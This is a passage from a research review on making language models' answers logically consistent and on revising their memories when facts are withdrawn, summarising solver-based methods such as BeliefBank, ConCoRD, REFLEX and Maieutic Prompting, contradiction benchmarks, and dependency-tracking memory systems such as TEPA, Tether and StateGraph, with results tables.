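| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Relevant reminders and solver | 86.6 | 97.0 |

F1 serves as the measure of accuracy because most of the statements are false, so a model that rejected all of them would still get a high proportion right. Random reminders raised F1 by more than eight points without changing consistency, which shows that accuracy can improve on its own. With the solver alone, consistency was already 98 percent after the first batch, when F1 was only 72. F1 then rose with nearly every batch, presumably because each new answer gave the solver more to compare the others with.

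The raw model erred mostly by accepting false statements, which rules can catch when they conflict with true ones. It accepted about 98 percent of the true statements, but only 54 percent of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it agreed that a poodle is a bathroom and that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. The solver rejected "a pine is a vertebrate" because rejecting "a pine is a plant" would have conflicted with other answers, such as "a pine is a tree". A model that mostly denied true statements would have given the solver fewer correct answers to check the others against.

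The answer key also favoured the solver. The researchers labelled some facts by hand and derived the others with the same rules that the solver later enforced. An answer that broke a rule was therefore likely to count as wrong, so part of the gain in F1 follows by construction from the gain in consistency.

### Rules that nobody wrote by hand

Collecting constraints is feasible for animals and plants, but an assistant gives advice on almost anything. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) replaces the supplied rules with a second model, a natural-language-inference model that estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The paper's system, ConCoRD, applies this model to pairs of candidate answers and turns the estimates into weighted constraints for the solver.

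In their illustration, a model's first choice for the capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia is Tbilisi. The inference model detects that the two answers conflict. The solver keeps Tbilisi for Georgia and switches to the model's second choice for Afghanistan, Kabul. The system can only choose among answers the model has proposed, so it could not have made this correction if the model had not proposed Kabul.

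Mitchell and colleagues also addressed an issue related to the rat problem. If a statement implies a hundred others, accepting it breaks a rule for each of the hundred that the model gets wrong. A few such errors can make the solver reject a correct statement even if the model agrees with most of its consequences. They corrected for this by rewarding the solver for accepting a statement together with its consequence, which consistently improved the results.

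*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) extends this approach with REFLEX, a system that gets its rules from the language model being checked. For each answer to a multiple-choice question, REFLEX prompts the model for statements that would imply it. It then asks the model whether each statement is true and whether the statements do imply the answer. REFLEX repeats this process for the supporting statements and for the negation of every statement. The resulting graph averages more than 350 statements per question, and a solver removes the conflicts.

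For example, the model outputs that both giraffes and spiders give live birth, with more confidence about spiders. Its reasons for the giraffe claim are that giraffes are mammals and that mammals give live birth. Its reasons for the spider claim include that a spider is a rodent, which it does not affirm when asked directly. After weighing these answers, the solver keeps only the claim that giraffes give live birth.

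The three systems changed the scores as follows, in percent:

| System and test | Source of the rules | Consistency | F1 or accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank, solver only | People and public databases | 72.5 to 96.0 | 69.3 to 85.8 |
| ConCoRD, BeliefBank data | A separate inference model | 83.5 to 92.0 | 83.1 to 91.4 |
| REFLEX, EntailmentBank | The model itself | 87.0 to 96.1 | 79.4 to 79.9 |
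| REFLEX, OBQA | The model itself | 88.2 to 95.9 | 74.0 to 75.0 |
| REFLEX, QuaRTz | The model itself | 85.7 to 96.6 | 80.2 to 80.0 |

The first two rows start from different scores although both used the same size of Macaw, so only the changes within a row are informative. In the last three rows, which report accuracy on science questions, consistency rose by 8 to 11 points but accuracy changed by at most one point.

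### Where the extra accuracy comes from

One explanation for this pattern is that accuracy rises mainly when the rules add knowledge the model lacked. BeliefBank's rules contained biological facts that people had checked, while REFLEX's rules came from the same model that made the mistakes.

One reason to expect this is that false answers can be as logically consistent as true ones. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, encountered this problem when they trained a model to follow rules instead of using a solver. Their training objective penalizes the model according to the probability that its answers break a rule. Under one rule, a daffodil is mortal if it is a flower. Suppose a model gives "flower" a probability of 0.9 and "mortal" a probability of 0.3. If we treat the answers as independent, the probability that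 they break the rule is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

Training could raise "mortal" to 0.9, which would reduce the probability of breaking the rule to 0.09. It could also lower "flower" to 0.1, which would reduce that probability to 0.07. The second change makes the model slightly more consistent than the first does, but clearly less accurate. Calanzone and colleagues note that their objective "can hinder factuality" for this kind of reason, and they solved the problem by adding known facts to the training data. Once those data fix "flower" as true, the model can satisfy the rule only by accepting "mortal".

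They trained Macaw on facts about seven animals and plants, together with BeliefBank's rules, and tested it on others. F1 rose from 81 to 96 percent and consistency from 83 to 99 percent, while ConCoRD scored 91 percent on both. When they trained Macaw on the same facts without the rules, it learned to reject nearly everything, because about nine in ten statements in the data were false. Its F1 fell to 3 percent, though its consistency was still 72 percent.

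Two other results are harder to explain by outside knowledge alone. Mitchell and colleagues also ran their solver with the hand-collected constraints from the BeliefBank dataset in place of the estimated ones. If only outside knowledge mattered, the hand-collected constraints should have done at least as well. With the smaller version of Macaw, they produced higher consistency (93.4 percent against 92.0) but lower F1 (86.2 percent against 91.4). With the larger version, they did worse on both measures.

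The inference model is also an outside source, since it learned from sentence pairs that people labelled, so this comparison doesn't show that a model can correct itself unaided. But it shows that the quality of the rules matters as well as their origin. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that estimating relations and filtering out the doubtful ones may work better than rigidly applying rules fixed in advance. For example, "birds can fly" is a good general rule but gives the wrong answer for penguins.

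The stronger counterexample is *Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), which used GPT-3's own explanations. The method prompted the model to explain why a statement is true and also why it is false. Asked whether Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars, the model might explain that he isn't because he is a character in Star Trek. The software then checked whether the model gave opposite answers to each explanation and its negation. If the model gave the same answer to both, the software prompted it to explain that explanation in turn, and discarded any branch that never reached a statement the model judged consistently. A solver then found the best overall set of true or false labels for the remaining statements, including the original one.

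On Com2Sense, a test of common sense, GPT-3 scored 58.1 percent when it answered directly and 61.4 percent with majority voting. The solver raised the score to 65.6 percent using only GPT-3's explanations and probabilities, and to 72.5 percent when a separate inference model judged how the explanations related to one another. About half of the 14-point gain over direct answering therefore did not depend on the inference model. Jung and colleagues chose their settings using the same questions, which may have inflated these scores somewhat.

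A solver can use a model's own answers because some are more reliable than others. If the errors are scattered, the correct answers around them are numerous or confident enough to outweigh them. Jung and colleagues strengthened this effect by discarding explanations on which the model was inconsistent. GPT-3 also started close to the 50 percent accuracy expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve than the model in REFLEX.

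When several errors support one another, the solver can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The REFLEX model assigned high confidence to two false statements, that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water. It had correctly labeled as false the statement that river deltas are reservoirs that always provide fresh water, but the solver changed that label to true to make it consistent with the other two. When Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX answered wrongly, uncorrected false beliefs contributed to about 30 percent of the errors. In roughly another 30 percent, the model had not generated a rule it needed, such as that a person can survive with one lung.

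Most of the large gains therefore seem to come from outside knowledge, and a smaller part from using a model's steadier answers to correct its less steady ones. A commitment ledger would need both, because nobody can write rules in advance for every subject on which an assistant gives advice.

### Testing whether a whole set of answers can be true

The measure τ examines one rule at a time, so a good score can hide the fact that most sets of answers contain a contradiction. At 96 percent consistency, a set with 50 applicable rules would still break two of them on average. Comparing the answers in pairs can miss contradictions altogether. Suppose an assistant makes three statements about the statistics course:

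- It meets on Tuesday or Thursday.
- It does not meet on Tuesday.
- It does not meet on Thursday.

Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that larger sets like this also exist, so checking every pair cannot guarantee that a collection of statements is consistent.

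Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, test entire sets of answers for contradictions. Their benchmark has 390 "case files", each a list of premises about a topic such as a meeting schedule or access to a building. A model answers about five related questions on a case. For each one, it says whether the premises prove a statement, contradict it or leave it unknown. The method works through the answers in four steps.

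**Extracting commitments.** The language model translates each answer into logic. For example, T could stand for "the course meets on Tuesday" and H for "the course meets on Thursday", with T ∨ H (at least one is true) as the only premise. If the model answers that the premise contradicts T, its commitment is ¬T. If it answers "unknown", there is no commitment.

**Testing satisfiability.** After each answer, a solver checks whether the premises and all the commitments so far can all be true. T ∨ H and ¬T can both be true, so the software accepts the first answer. If the model's next answer is that the premises also contradict H, the software adds ¬H, and no assignment of truth values satisfies all three formulas.

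The solver finds an unsatisfiable core, which is a group of commitments that cannot all be true given the premises. One way to find a small core is to remove commitments one at a time, putting one back only if its removal resolves the contradiction. Suppose the model had also said that the course starts at seven. Removing that statement leaves the contradiction, but removing either ¬T or ¬H resolves it, so the core is {¬T, ¬H}.

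To repair a contradiction, the software shows the model the conflict and prompts it for a revision. The model can change its latest answer, weaken the commitment extracted from that answer, or withdraw earlier commitments. Among the revisions that restore satisfiability, the software selects the one that withdraws the fewest earlier commitments, breaking ties in favor of one that leaves the latest answer unchanged. After two failed attempts, the software changes the latest answer to "unknown".

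In the example, changing the second answer to "unknown" removes the conflict, but the bundle is still wrong. The premises don't settle either day, so both answers should have been "unknown", but the model is still committed to ¬T. That commitment also implies that the course meets on Thursday, which the model now answers is "unknown". The satisfiability test doesn't detect this because an "unknown" answer adds nothing to test.

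Salla and colleagues' main measure of consistency is the share of bundles in which all the commitments can be true together. Revision cost is the average number of commitments that would have to change to make a bundle satisfiable, and contradiction density is the share of answers that turn a consistent set into an inconsistent one. Before the repair, a bundle with just the two answers about the days would count as inconsistent, with a revision cost of 1 and a contradiction density of one half.

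The results for DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate of the five models they tested most fully, were:

| Method | Accuracy | Consistent bundles | Revision cost | Relative running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| Written reasoning first | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.7 | 1.16 |
| Majority voting over 20 samples | 0.86 | 0.63 | 1.6 | 2.75 |
| Solver check without repair | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 1.30 |
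| Solver check with repair | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.3 | 1.55 |

Majority voting was the most accurate method but left more than a third of the bundles inconsistent. It settles each question separately, so the winning answers can contradict each other. If each of five answers were right 86 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would be right in only 47 percent of bundles. The solver with repair was almost as accurate and far more consistent, and it took a little over half the running time. The other four models showed the same pattern.

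The five-point accuracy gain also fits the outside-knowledge explanation, since the solver can compare each answer with the premises. If the formal version of the premises is complete and correct, a solver can find the right label without the model's answers, by checking whether the premises allow T to be true and whether they allow it to be false. Real conversations, however, rarely come with a complete list of premises.

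Salla and colleagues report two different sets of starting scores for DeepSeek-R1 and do not explain the difference. One table gives an accuracy of 0.80 with 56 percent of bundles consistent, while a second gives 0.68 and 62 percent. Repair improves both scores in both tables, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its exact size.

The second table is also offered as evidence that the gains don't come from abstaining more often, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. With the solver check alone, consistent bundles rose from 62 to 92 percent, while "unknown" answers rose only from 18 to 19 percent. Yet this version of the method removes a contradiction by changing an answer to "unknown", so making another 30 percent of bundles consistent, with about five questions each, should have raised the share of "unknown" answers by around six points.

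### When the translation is wrong

A solver reasons correctly about the formulas it receives, but those formulas may not match the model's output. Salla and colleagues checked a sample of extracted commitments by hand and found 91 to 95 percent correct, depending on the kind of case. Most errors came from complicated premises and from conclusions that took several steps of reasoning. They report that their system returned "unknown" when extraction failed, which avoids false approval but leaves the question unanswered.

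In *From Errors to Proofs*, Sarkar (2026) had a language model translate 77 puzzles about things like seating plans, timetables and work rosters into formal constraints, and a solver then looked for a solution to each. When the solver finds none, the puzzle may really have no solution, or the model may have added a requirement that the text never stated, and the solver's result is the same in both cases.

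Sarkar therefore gave the model the smallest conflicting set of its own constraints and asked whether it had mistranslated one of them. For a roster with six workers and five days, the set contained one constraint on staffing for the final day and a limit on how much each worker could work. The model identified its staffing requirement as too strict, corrected it and got a valid roster.

This kind of feedback helped most with a weaker model. When that model received only the solver's message, it kept changing its constraints until it had a "solution" for 79 percent of the impossible puzzles, compared with 7 percent when it could see the conflicting set. There were only 14 impossible puzzles, but the difference is large. A ledger program could use this finding, because a model told only that its new statement conflicts with the record may discard entries until the warning stops.

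Gemma 4 31B, the stronger model, solved 98.7 percent of the puzzles when it wrote out its reasoning, and 89.6 percent when it translated them for the solver and repaired its mistakes. With the solver, it solved every puzzle in six of the seven categories. The exception was rosters, which require counting across many people and days, where repair raised its score from zero to only 33 percent. The solver's advantage is that it can prove that a set of constraints has no solution, though the proof applies to the puzzle only if the translation is right.

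### Conflicts in ordinary prose

Much of what an assistant says is hard to translate into logic. "You'd probably enjoy the course" and "I wouldn't spend your evenings on it" are in tension, but it isn't obvious how to express that in formulas. For such statements, a language model has to judge consistency instead of the solver.

He and colleagues keep the solver's method and replace only the test. Their system, QXR, uses a language model to judge whether a group of claims is coherent. If it isn't, QXR splits the group and tests again, keeping one half as background while it searches the other to catch conflicts between the halves. Once it has found the smallest conflicting groups, it deletes a small set of claims that includes at least one from each. If claims 1, 2 and 3 conflict and claims 3 and 4 conflict, deleting claim 3 resolves both conflicts.

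If the judge never errs, the number of questions needed to find a conflict among *k* of *n* claims grows roughly as *k* log *n*. Finding three conflicting claims among 64 should take a few dozen questions, whereas testing every group of three would take 41,664. On collections of factual claims, He and colleagues found that QXR preserved substantially more valid claims than asking a model to judge the whole collection at once. But the smallest deletion that restores consistency may not remove the false claims. In the example with claims 1 to 4, claim 3 might be true and claims 1 and 4 false.

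All of this depends on how well a model recognizes a contradiction in the first place. Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, tested this on 500 dialogues, half of which contained a reply that contradicted something the same speaker had said earlier. VISTA splits each reply into separate claims and compares them with a store of claims from previous turns, so it resembles a commitment ledger. The researchers tried it with the store alone, with the full dialogue alone and with both. They also tried a simpler method in which a model judged the dialogue without splitting it into claims. The F1 scores for detecting contradictions, in percent, were:

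| Model | Stored claims only | Dialogue without stored claims | Both | Simple judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 85.1 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 76.2 | 82.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 50.0 | 72.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.6 | 69.9 | 74.6 | 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 19.1 | 42.7 | 67.0 |

Stored claims alone did worst with every model, because a claim can lose its meaning outside the conversation. In one dialogue, a speaker says that their brother lives out of town and later that he lives in the city. Both claims are clearly about the same brother when read in the dialogue, but as separate entries they could be about different brothers.

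The stored claims still helped when the model also had the dialogue, adding about 23 points for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B but only one for GPT-5. Lewis and colleagues suggest that weaker models have more trouble finding the relevant earlier statements on their own. For GPT-5, the simple judge did better than the full system. The simple judge's high score with Llama is misleading, because Llama labelled most of the dialogues contradictory and was right in only 52 percent of those cases.

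These models are no longer the newest, and current ones may do better. But any detector will have a harder task in normal use, because contradictions are much rarer there than in the test set, where half the dialogues contain one. With both sources of information, GPT-5 caught 86 percent of the contradictory dialogues and wrongly flagged about 14 percent of the others. If one reply in 20 contradicted an earlier statement and these rates stayed the same, about three in four of its warnings would be false alarms. A ledger that automatically withdrew an entry after each warning would remove far more sound commitments than contradictory ones.

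## Withdrawing an entry and what was concluded from it

When an entry is withdrawn from a ledger, the conclusions that rested on it should be withdrawn too, unless they have another reason to support them. In Doyle's system, for example, the single-machine recommendation stayed while the budget still supported it. Without a ledger, many language models drop all of these conclusions, including those that still have support.

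### Conclusions that lose one of their reasons

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, asked ten open-weight models to choose the candidate who had priority or, if nobody did, the one with the highest score. Suppose A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority. The models initially answered such questions with 100 percent accuracy. The researchers then withdrew the statement that B has priority and asked again. B is still the right choice, because B has the highest score. In a matching set of cases, someone else had the highest score, so the answer should change.

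After the withdrawal, the models were right in 93.1 percent of the cases where the answer should change, but in only 46.7 percent of those where it should stay the same. Guessing among three candidates would be right 33 percent of the time.

The 93.1 percent overstates how well the models handle a withdrawal. In their written reasoning, some models treat the loss of priority as a disqualification and compare only the other two candidates. A model that always did this would be right whenever the answer should change and wrong whenever it should stay. Qwen3-14B came close, scoring 100 percent on the first kind of case and 17 percent on the second. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller and older model, scored 97 and 91 percent, so not every model has this fault.

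Park and colleagues found the same pattern on two sets of logic problems. On FOLIO, the models were right in 81 percent of the cases where the answer should change and 31 percent of those where it should stay the same. On ProofWriter, the figures were 42 and 29 percent. The pattern reversed on bAbI, which involves keeping track of a changing situation, where the figures were 56 and 65 percent. The models had also made many mistakes on these three sets before anyone withdrew anything, so the retraction did not cause every error.

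On the selection task, letting the models write a brief explanation before answering raised accuracy from 46.7 to 74.5 percent where the answer should stay the same and barely changed it where the answer should change. Instructions helped much less. Asking five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised the share of correct answers they kept by an average of 3.2 points across the four data sets, while asking them to be accurate raised it by 1.4.

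Fine-tuning had the largest effect. Training on 500 to 1,000 examples from one data set raised the share of correct answers kept on that data set by 32 to 53 percentage points, averaged over the five models. Qwen3-14B rose from 17 to nearly 100 percent on the selection task. But models trained on the selection task gained only 2 to 6 points on the other three, so they may have mostly learned the task's format. All ten models had 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

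A language model also has a difficulty that a truth-maintenance system does not, because the withdrawn sentence and the model's earlier answer both remain in its context. It has to disregard the sentence without automatically rejecting the answer.

### When old entries are worse than none

A ledger that never withdraws anything avoids needless reversals, but it can leave an agent worse off than having no memory. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulated agent that chooses tools for a series of tasks. The agent learns whether each choice worked and stores the result under a key that combines task type, subject area and input type. A hidden setting determines which tool works. At some point the setting reverses, and choices that used to succeed start to fail.

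| Memory | Success rate during the full reversal |
|---|---|
| None | 0.309 |
| Append-only: every entry stays active | 0.210 |
| Last-write-wins: a new entry replaces the old one under the same key | 0.210 |
| TEPA: conflicting evidence retires an entry | 0.950 |

The agent succeeded about a third less often with append-only memory than with no memory at all. In this test, the last-write-wins memory replaced old entries with new ones but stored only successes. An agent that follows an outdated entry keeps failing, so it doesn't get the success that would overwrite the entry.

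TEPA counts failures as well. For each entry, it counts supporting observations, *s*, and conflicting ones, *f*, and estimates the probability that the entry still holds as (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2). It retires the entry if this estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the recent success rate falls below 0.34 after at least three outcomes.

The recent rate is needed for entries with a long record of success, because after 20 supporting observations it would take 49 conflicting ones to bring the overall estimate below 0.3. A replacement becomes a candidate after three supporting observations and can then become active if its own estimate is at least 0.6. Retired entries go into an archive, where an auditor can read them but the agent's ordinary searches cannot find them.

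Zhou and colleagues also derive a condition under which memory does harm. If an agent retrieves a stale entry with probability ξ and then follows it with probability η, its success rate is at least ξη lower than if the entry had been retired. The agent would do better with no memory if ξη exceeds the benefit it gets from entries that are still correct. For example, an agent that retrieves a stale entry 80 percent of the time and then follows it 90 percent of the time loses at least 72 percentage points, which the correct entries are unlikely to make up.

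Fixed programs made the choices in the tool simulation, so its results describe the memory rule, not how a language model would behave. When Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek-v4-Flash to answer questions about a stream of explicitly stated facts, TEPA only matched last-write-wins, so simple replacement is enough when somebody states the new value.

TEPA's rule also applies only to entries with the same key. If new evidence retires "the server has no graphics card", a recommendation that relied on it stays active under its own key. A ledger needs justifications to find that recommendation.

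### Following the recorded reasons

He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, combine a language model with a record-keeper much like Doyle's. The language model, called the Interpreter, classifies each utterance in a conversation as one or more of eight operations. A conventional program then updates a dependency map, which stores each claim, who has committed to it, the claims it rests on and its standing. A claim can be active, weakened, abandoned or resolved. In a conversation about the data project, the operations might look like this:

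| Operation | Example | Effect on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | "The data set is small." | Adds an active claim that rests on no other |
| Hypothesize | "Then one machine should do." | Adds an active claim with links to the claims behind it |
| Support | "The budget only covers one anyway." | Links an existing claim to the new evidence |
| Undermine | "Last month's file was four times that size." | Records an attack and changes the claim from active to weakened |
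| Revise | "So the data set isn't small after all." | Marks the claim as abandoned |
| Expand awareness | "We could also rent a server." | Adds a possibility that nobody had considered, without committing anyone to it |
| Resolve | "Agreed, we'll use one machine." | Marks a claim as resolved if no attack on it is on record |
| Question | "Does library L need a graphics card?" | Adds an open question |

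Before the assistant makes a new statement, the program can check whether the conversation still supports it. The program matches the statement to a claim in the map, then follows the links to every claim it depends on, directly or indirectly. The statement passes only if the matched claim and all the claims it depends on are active or resolved. If the statement matches no claim, it fails. Following the links takes time proportional to the size of the map, because the program visits each claim and link at most once and doesn't call a language model.

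When someone withdraws a claim, the program follows the links in the opposite direction and collects everything that depends on that claim, directly or through other claims. He, Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a team that has six weeks to add live collaboration to a document editor. Alice, the product lead, decides to use a library called Yjs with a central server. The map records three assumptions behind her decision: documents are short, people edit them in bursts, and the company hasn't confirmed a plan to support long-running project documents. Bob, an engineer, objects that the data Yjs stores grows with every edit, and the map records his dissent.

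A week later, the company confirms the plan. The program searches for records that depend on the third assumption, finds only Alice's decision, and flags it for review without changing its status. The team had also ruled out writing its own software because of the six-week deadline. That conclusion isn't linked to the withdrawn assumption, so the team doesn't need to discuss it again.

He, Hu and colleagues prove that this procedure finds exactly the claims with a recorded path to the withdrawn one. In their test on 64 scenarios where the links were already known, following the links all the way found the right set every time, while looking only at direct dependents found it in 13. GPT-4o got 64 right when it saw only the relevant chain and 61 when it saw the whole case, which ran to about 51,000 tokens. The program's advantages are that it gives the same result every time and takes less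 than a microsecond, even after 2,000 turns.

Because every supporting claim must stand, each reason added through the Support operation gives a claim one more way to fail. If the data set turns out to be large, the check rejects "one machine should do" even though the budget still supports it, much as Qwen3-14B rejected a candidate who still had the highest score. Doyle's separate justifications avoid this problem. The Interpreter could avoid it too by entering the recommendation twice, once for each reason, but none of the eight operations requires it to. The damage is smaller than in the selection task if the program only flags the claim for review.

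### Results with supplied and extracted updates

He, Hu and colleagues first tested the map with updates supplied by the benchmarks, so that the Interpreter could not introduce errors. ReviseQA has 930 scenarios, each with a conclusion that the model must judge again after each of seven changes to the premises. A second test, from MemoryAgentBench, supplies up to 18,332 numbered facts, of which later facts replace 35 to 40 percent. Some of its questions need one fact and others need several. The percentages of correct results were:

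| Test | Model | Full text | Retrieval | Dependency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReviseQA, all seven answers right | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8 | 14.9 | 20.2 |
| ReviseQA, all seven answers right | GPT-4o | 16.1 | 24.2 | 34.8 |
| Replaced facts, one needed | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3 | 46.3 | 97.5 |
| Replaced facts, one needed | GPT-4o | 40.0 | 95.0 | 97.8 |
| Replaced facts, several needed | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.5 | 4.0 | 64.2 |
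| Replaced facts, several needed | GPT-4o | 6.0 | 13.0 | 73.8 |

GPT-4o read the full text only for the shortest list of facts. With the map, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did better on ReviseQA than GPT-4o did with the full text. Even so, GPT-4o got all seven answers right in only about a third of the scenarios.

Another comparison shows how much of the gain on replaced facts comes from removing them and how much from following links between facts. For GPT-4o-mini, the researchers kept the ordinary search method but removed the replaced facts from the collection. Accuracy on questions that need one fact rose from 71 to 98 percent, as high as with the full method. On questions that need several facts, it rose only from 7 to 23 percent, and reaching 72 percent required following links. Marking which entries still stand therefore almost completely solves the problem for answers that depend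 on one entry, but it does little for answers that depend on a chain of entries.

In a second set of experiments, GPT-4o acted as the Interpreter and extracted every update from the text. On ReviseQA, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the earlier results. The Interpreter recorded a removal in 4,355 of the 4,361 steps that withdrew a premise the conclusion relied on. On the two shorter lists of facts, accuracy stayed within 1.5 points for the three models tested. GPT-4o used about 495,000 tokens to process a 32,000-token list. The shorter prompts saved that many tokens after about 15 questions, compared with giving the model the whole list every time.

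These texts state their changes clearly, but ordinary conversation often doesn't. On BEAM, a benchmark of 20 long conversations on varied subjects, the gain from extracted updates was much smaller. When a conversation had revised a relevant premise, the map scored 0.249 out of 1, compared with 0.202 for retrieval. When every premise still held, the map scored 0.347 and retrieval scored 0.353. On this benchmark, the Interpreter mainly had to detect that one statement replaced another, which is easier than identifying what a conclusion depends on.

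The researchers also tested how well models sort utterances into the eight operations, using an invented 13-turn conversation between engineers. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, labelled 63 percent of the turns completely correctly. It did so for only 30 percent of the turns where a claim changed standing or a new possibility came up, and mistakes on those turns damage the map most. It usually got part of the label right, and newer models may do better.

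### Known links and extracted links

PACMI and Tether are memory systems that pass a change in one entry on to the entries that depend on it. Human annotators supply the links between entries in PACMI, while Tether extracts them from conversations. Yiqi Wang of the University of Southern Queensland led the work on both systems and on StateGraph, described below, with overlapping teams, so their results don't independently confirm one another.

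*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each entry one of four validity states. Suppose an agent has planned a trip around Hotel X and then learns that the hotel is sold out. The entry that the new evidence replaces becomes "superseded". A claim that this entry supported becomes "needs verification", and a decision that used the claim becomes "historical only". An entry about a similar hotel with no link to the superseded entry remains "active". The program keeps the text of every entry, because the old plan is still the right answer if someone asks what the agent originally intended.

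The test has 100 cases, each with six entries and three questions. One question is about the current situation, one is based on the outdated fact, and one is about the past. With PACMI, the answering model made 3 errors on the 300 questions, compared with 29 for the strongest alternative. Rewriting entries in place led to correct answers on only 42 percent of the questions about the past, which is a good argument for marking entries instead of overwriting them.

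Passing changes along the links contributed little to these scores. Without it, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Wang, Liu and colleagues explain that each case has only six entries and five fit in the context, so the software retrieved the new evidence for almost every question and the answering model could usually work out the consequences itself. A separate check for outdated assumptions in the question mattered far more. Without that check, the model made 50 errors instead of 3 on the 100 questions that contained such an assumption.

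PACMI identified every affected entry, but all 100 cases use the same chain of three entries, and the program receives the links as input. The result shows that the code follows links correctly, but the test doesn't measure whether a system could find the links itself. It also doesn't measure whether a system would keep a conclusion that has a second source of support, because no case includes such a conclusion.

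*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests its system, Tether, on a larger problem. A simulated agent publishes software, data sets and other objects, and must not publish any that would fail verification. Each check has a cost, so the agent benefits from remembering earlier results. In one history, the user says in the first session that a library called grouse uses a model called aspen, which is signed with a key called onyx. All three pass verification. In session 23 the user mentions that somebody has revoked the key. In session 29 the user asks the agent to publish grouse.

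The agent's memory contains an accurate record that grouse passed, and the request does not mention the key. An agent with an ordinary memory of separate facts published the library without checking it. More facts in the context would not necessarily have helped. When the context contained nothing about the failed object and the agent decided from memory, it published 645 of 657 affected objects. It still published 199 of 318 when the context contained a record about that object.

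Tether adds one field to each verification result, listing the exact versions the result depends on. A language model fills in this field after each session, while the relevant statements are still in view. Before the agent reads an entry, a program checks the whole store. If anything the result depends on, directly or indirectly, has failed, the program changes "passed" to "unsettled" in the copy the agent receives. The agent then usually runs the check again.

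The table compares several memories on objects whose failure was further back in the chain. The last column covers all objects, including those that had not failed.

| Memory | Failing objects published (percent) | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None: check everything | 0 | 1.00 |
| Separate facts | 61.9 | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2 | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9 | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7 | 0.83 |
| Separate facts, all earlier passes withdrawn after any failure | 0.3 | 0.83 |
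| Tether | 0.3 | 0.63 |

A-Mem and Graphiti were fairly safe mainly because the agent rechecked most objects anyway. Withdrawing every earlier pass after any failure was as safe as Tether but required about a third more checks. The links therefore saved work compared with this cruder rule, and prevented many errors compared with a memory of separate facts.

Tether works out which results to withdraw each time the agent reads the store, and leaves the stored results unchanged. When the researchers instead saved "unsettled" in the store, the share of failing objects published rose from 0.3 to 2.0 percent. The model that writes later entries then read values that no session had stated and left more failed objects marked as passing. A commitment ledger could likewise store what the assistant said and withdrew, and compute the consequences when needed.

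In this simulated world, an object passes only if everything it rests on passes, so Tether's rule is correct there. Advice, however, often still holds after one of the reasons for it fails. If an assistant recommends a course because the student's job requires it and also because she would enjoy it, it should not withdraw the recommendation when the job changes.

### Changes that contradict nothing on record

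The revoked key's failure was announced, but new information can also undermine an entry without mentioning it. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has recorded that a user is free on Friday afternoon, has concluded that a three o'clock review is feasible, and is about to schedule it when the user mentions a flight that afternoon. The flight conflicts with the first entry, but the user has not mentioned the review, so an agent that corrects only the first entry may still schedule the review.

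The StateGraph system looks for possible links between entries using clues such as a shared task, words like "because", or a tool that used one entry to produce another. A language model then assesses whether the second entry in each pair would still hold if the first were no longer valid and all other evidence stayed the same. If it would not, the link is strict. If the first entry contributes to the second but its loss would not defeat it, the link is weak. If the second would be unaffected, the two are merely related and the system records no link.

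When an entry fails, StateGraph searches the rest of the store for independent support for each entry that strictly depends on it. The search excludes circular reasons and evidence from the failed path. If StateGraph finds support, the dependent entry stays current; otherwise, StateGraph withdraws it. Weakly dependent entries without other support become "uncertain". This is close to Doyle's procedure, except that StateGraph uses a language model to determine what supports what.

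StateChangeBench, by the same researchers, tests this on 50 invented cases. About a third include entries that should survive, for instance because they have independent support. The main score is F1 for the withdrawals. StateGraph scored 79.5 percent, and the researchers' own version of CUPMem, a system that also searches for the effects of a change, scored 64.3 percent. The gap was 7 points for entries one step from the change and 26 points for entries at least three steps away.

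Leaving out the search for independent support raised the rate of unnecessary withdrawals from 5 to 21 percent and lowered F1 to 68.2. This is good evidence that the search helps within this design. The evidence for the wider comparison is weaker, because there were only 10 to 15 cases at each distance, and the researchers ran no significance tests and no longer have a record of how many runs they averaged.

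Results are more mixed on STALE, a public benchmark by Chao and colleagues in which new observations invalidate an earlier memory without explicitly denying it. The benchmark tests whether a system recognizes the new state, rejects a question that assumes the old one, and adapts its behaviour. In the StateGraph study, StateGraph answered 52.0 percent correctly and CUPMem 51.7 percent, so StateGraph's large advantage on the researchers' own cases almost disappeared. The memory system LightMem often failed to adapt even after retrieving the new evidence.

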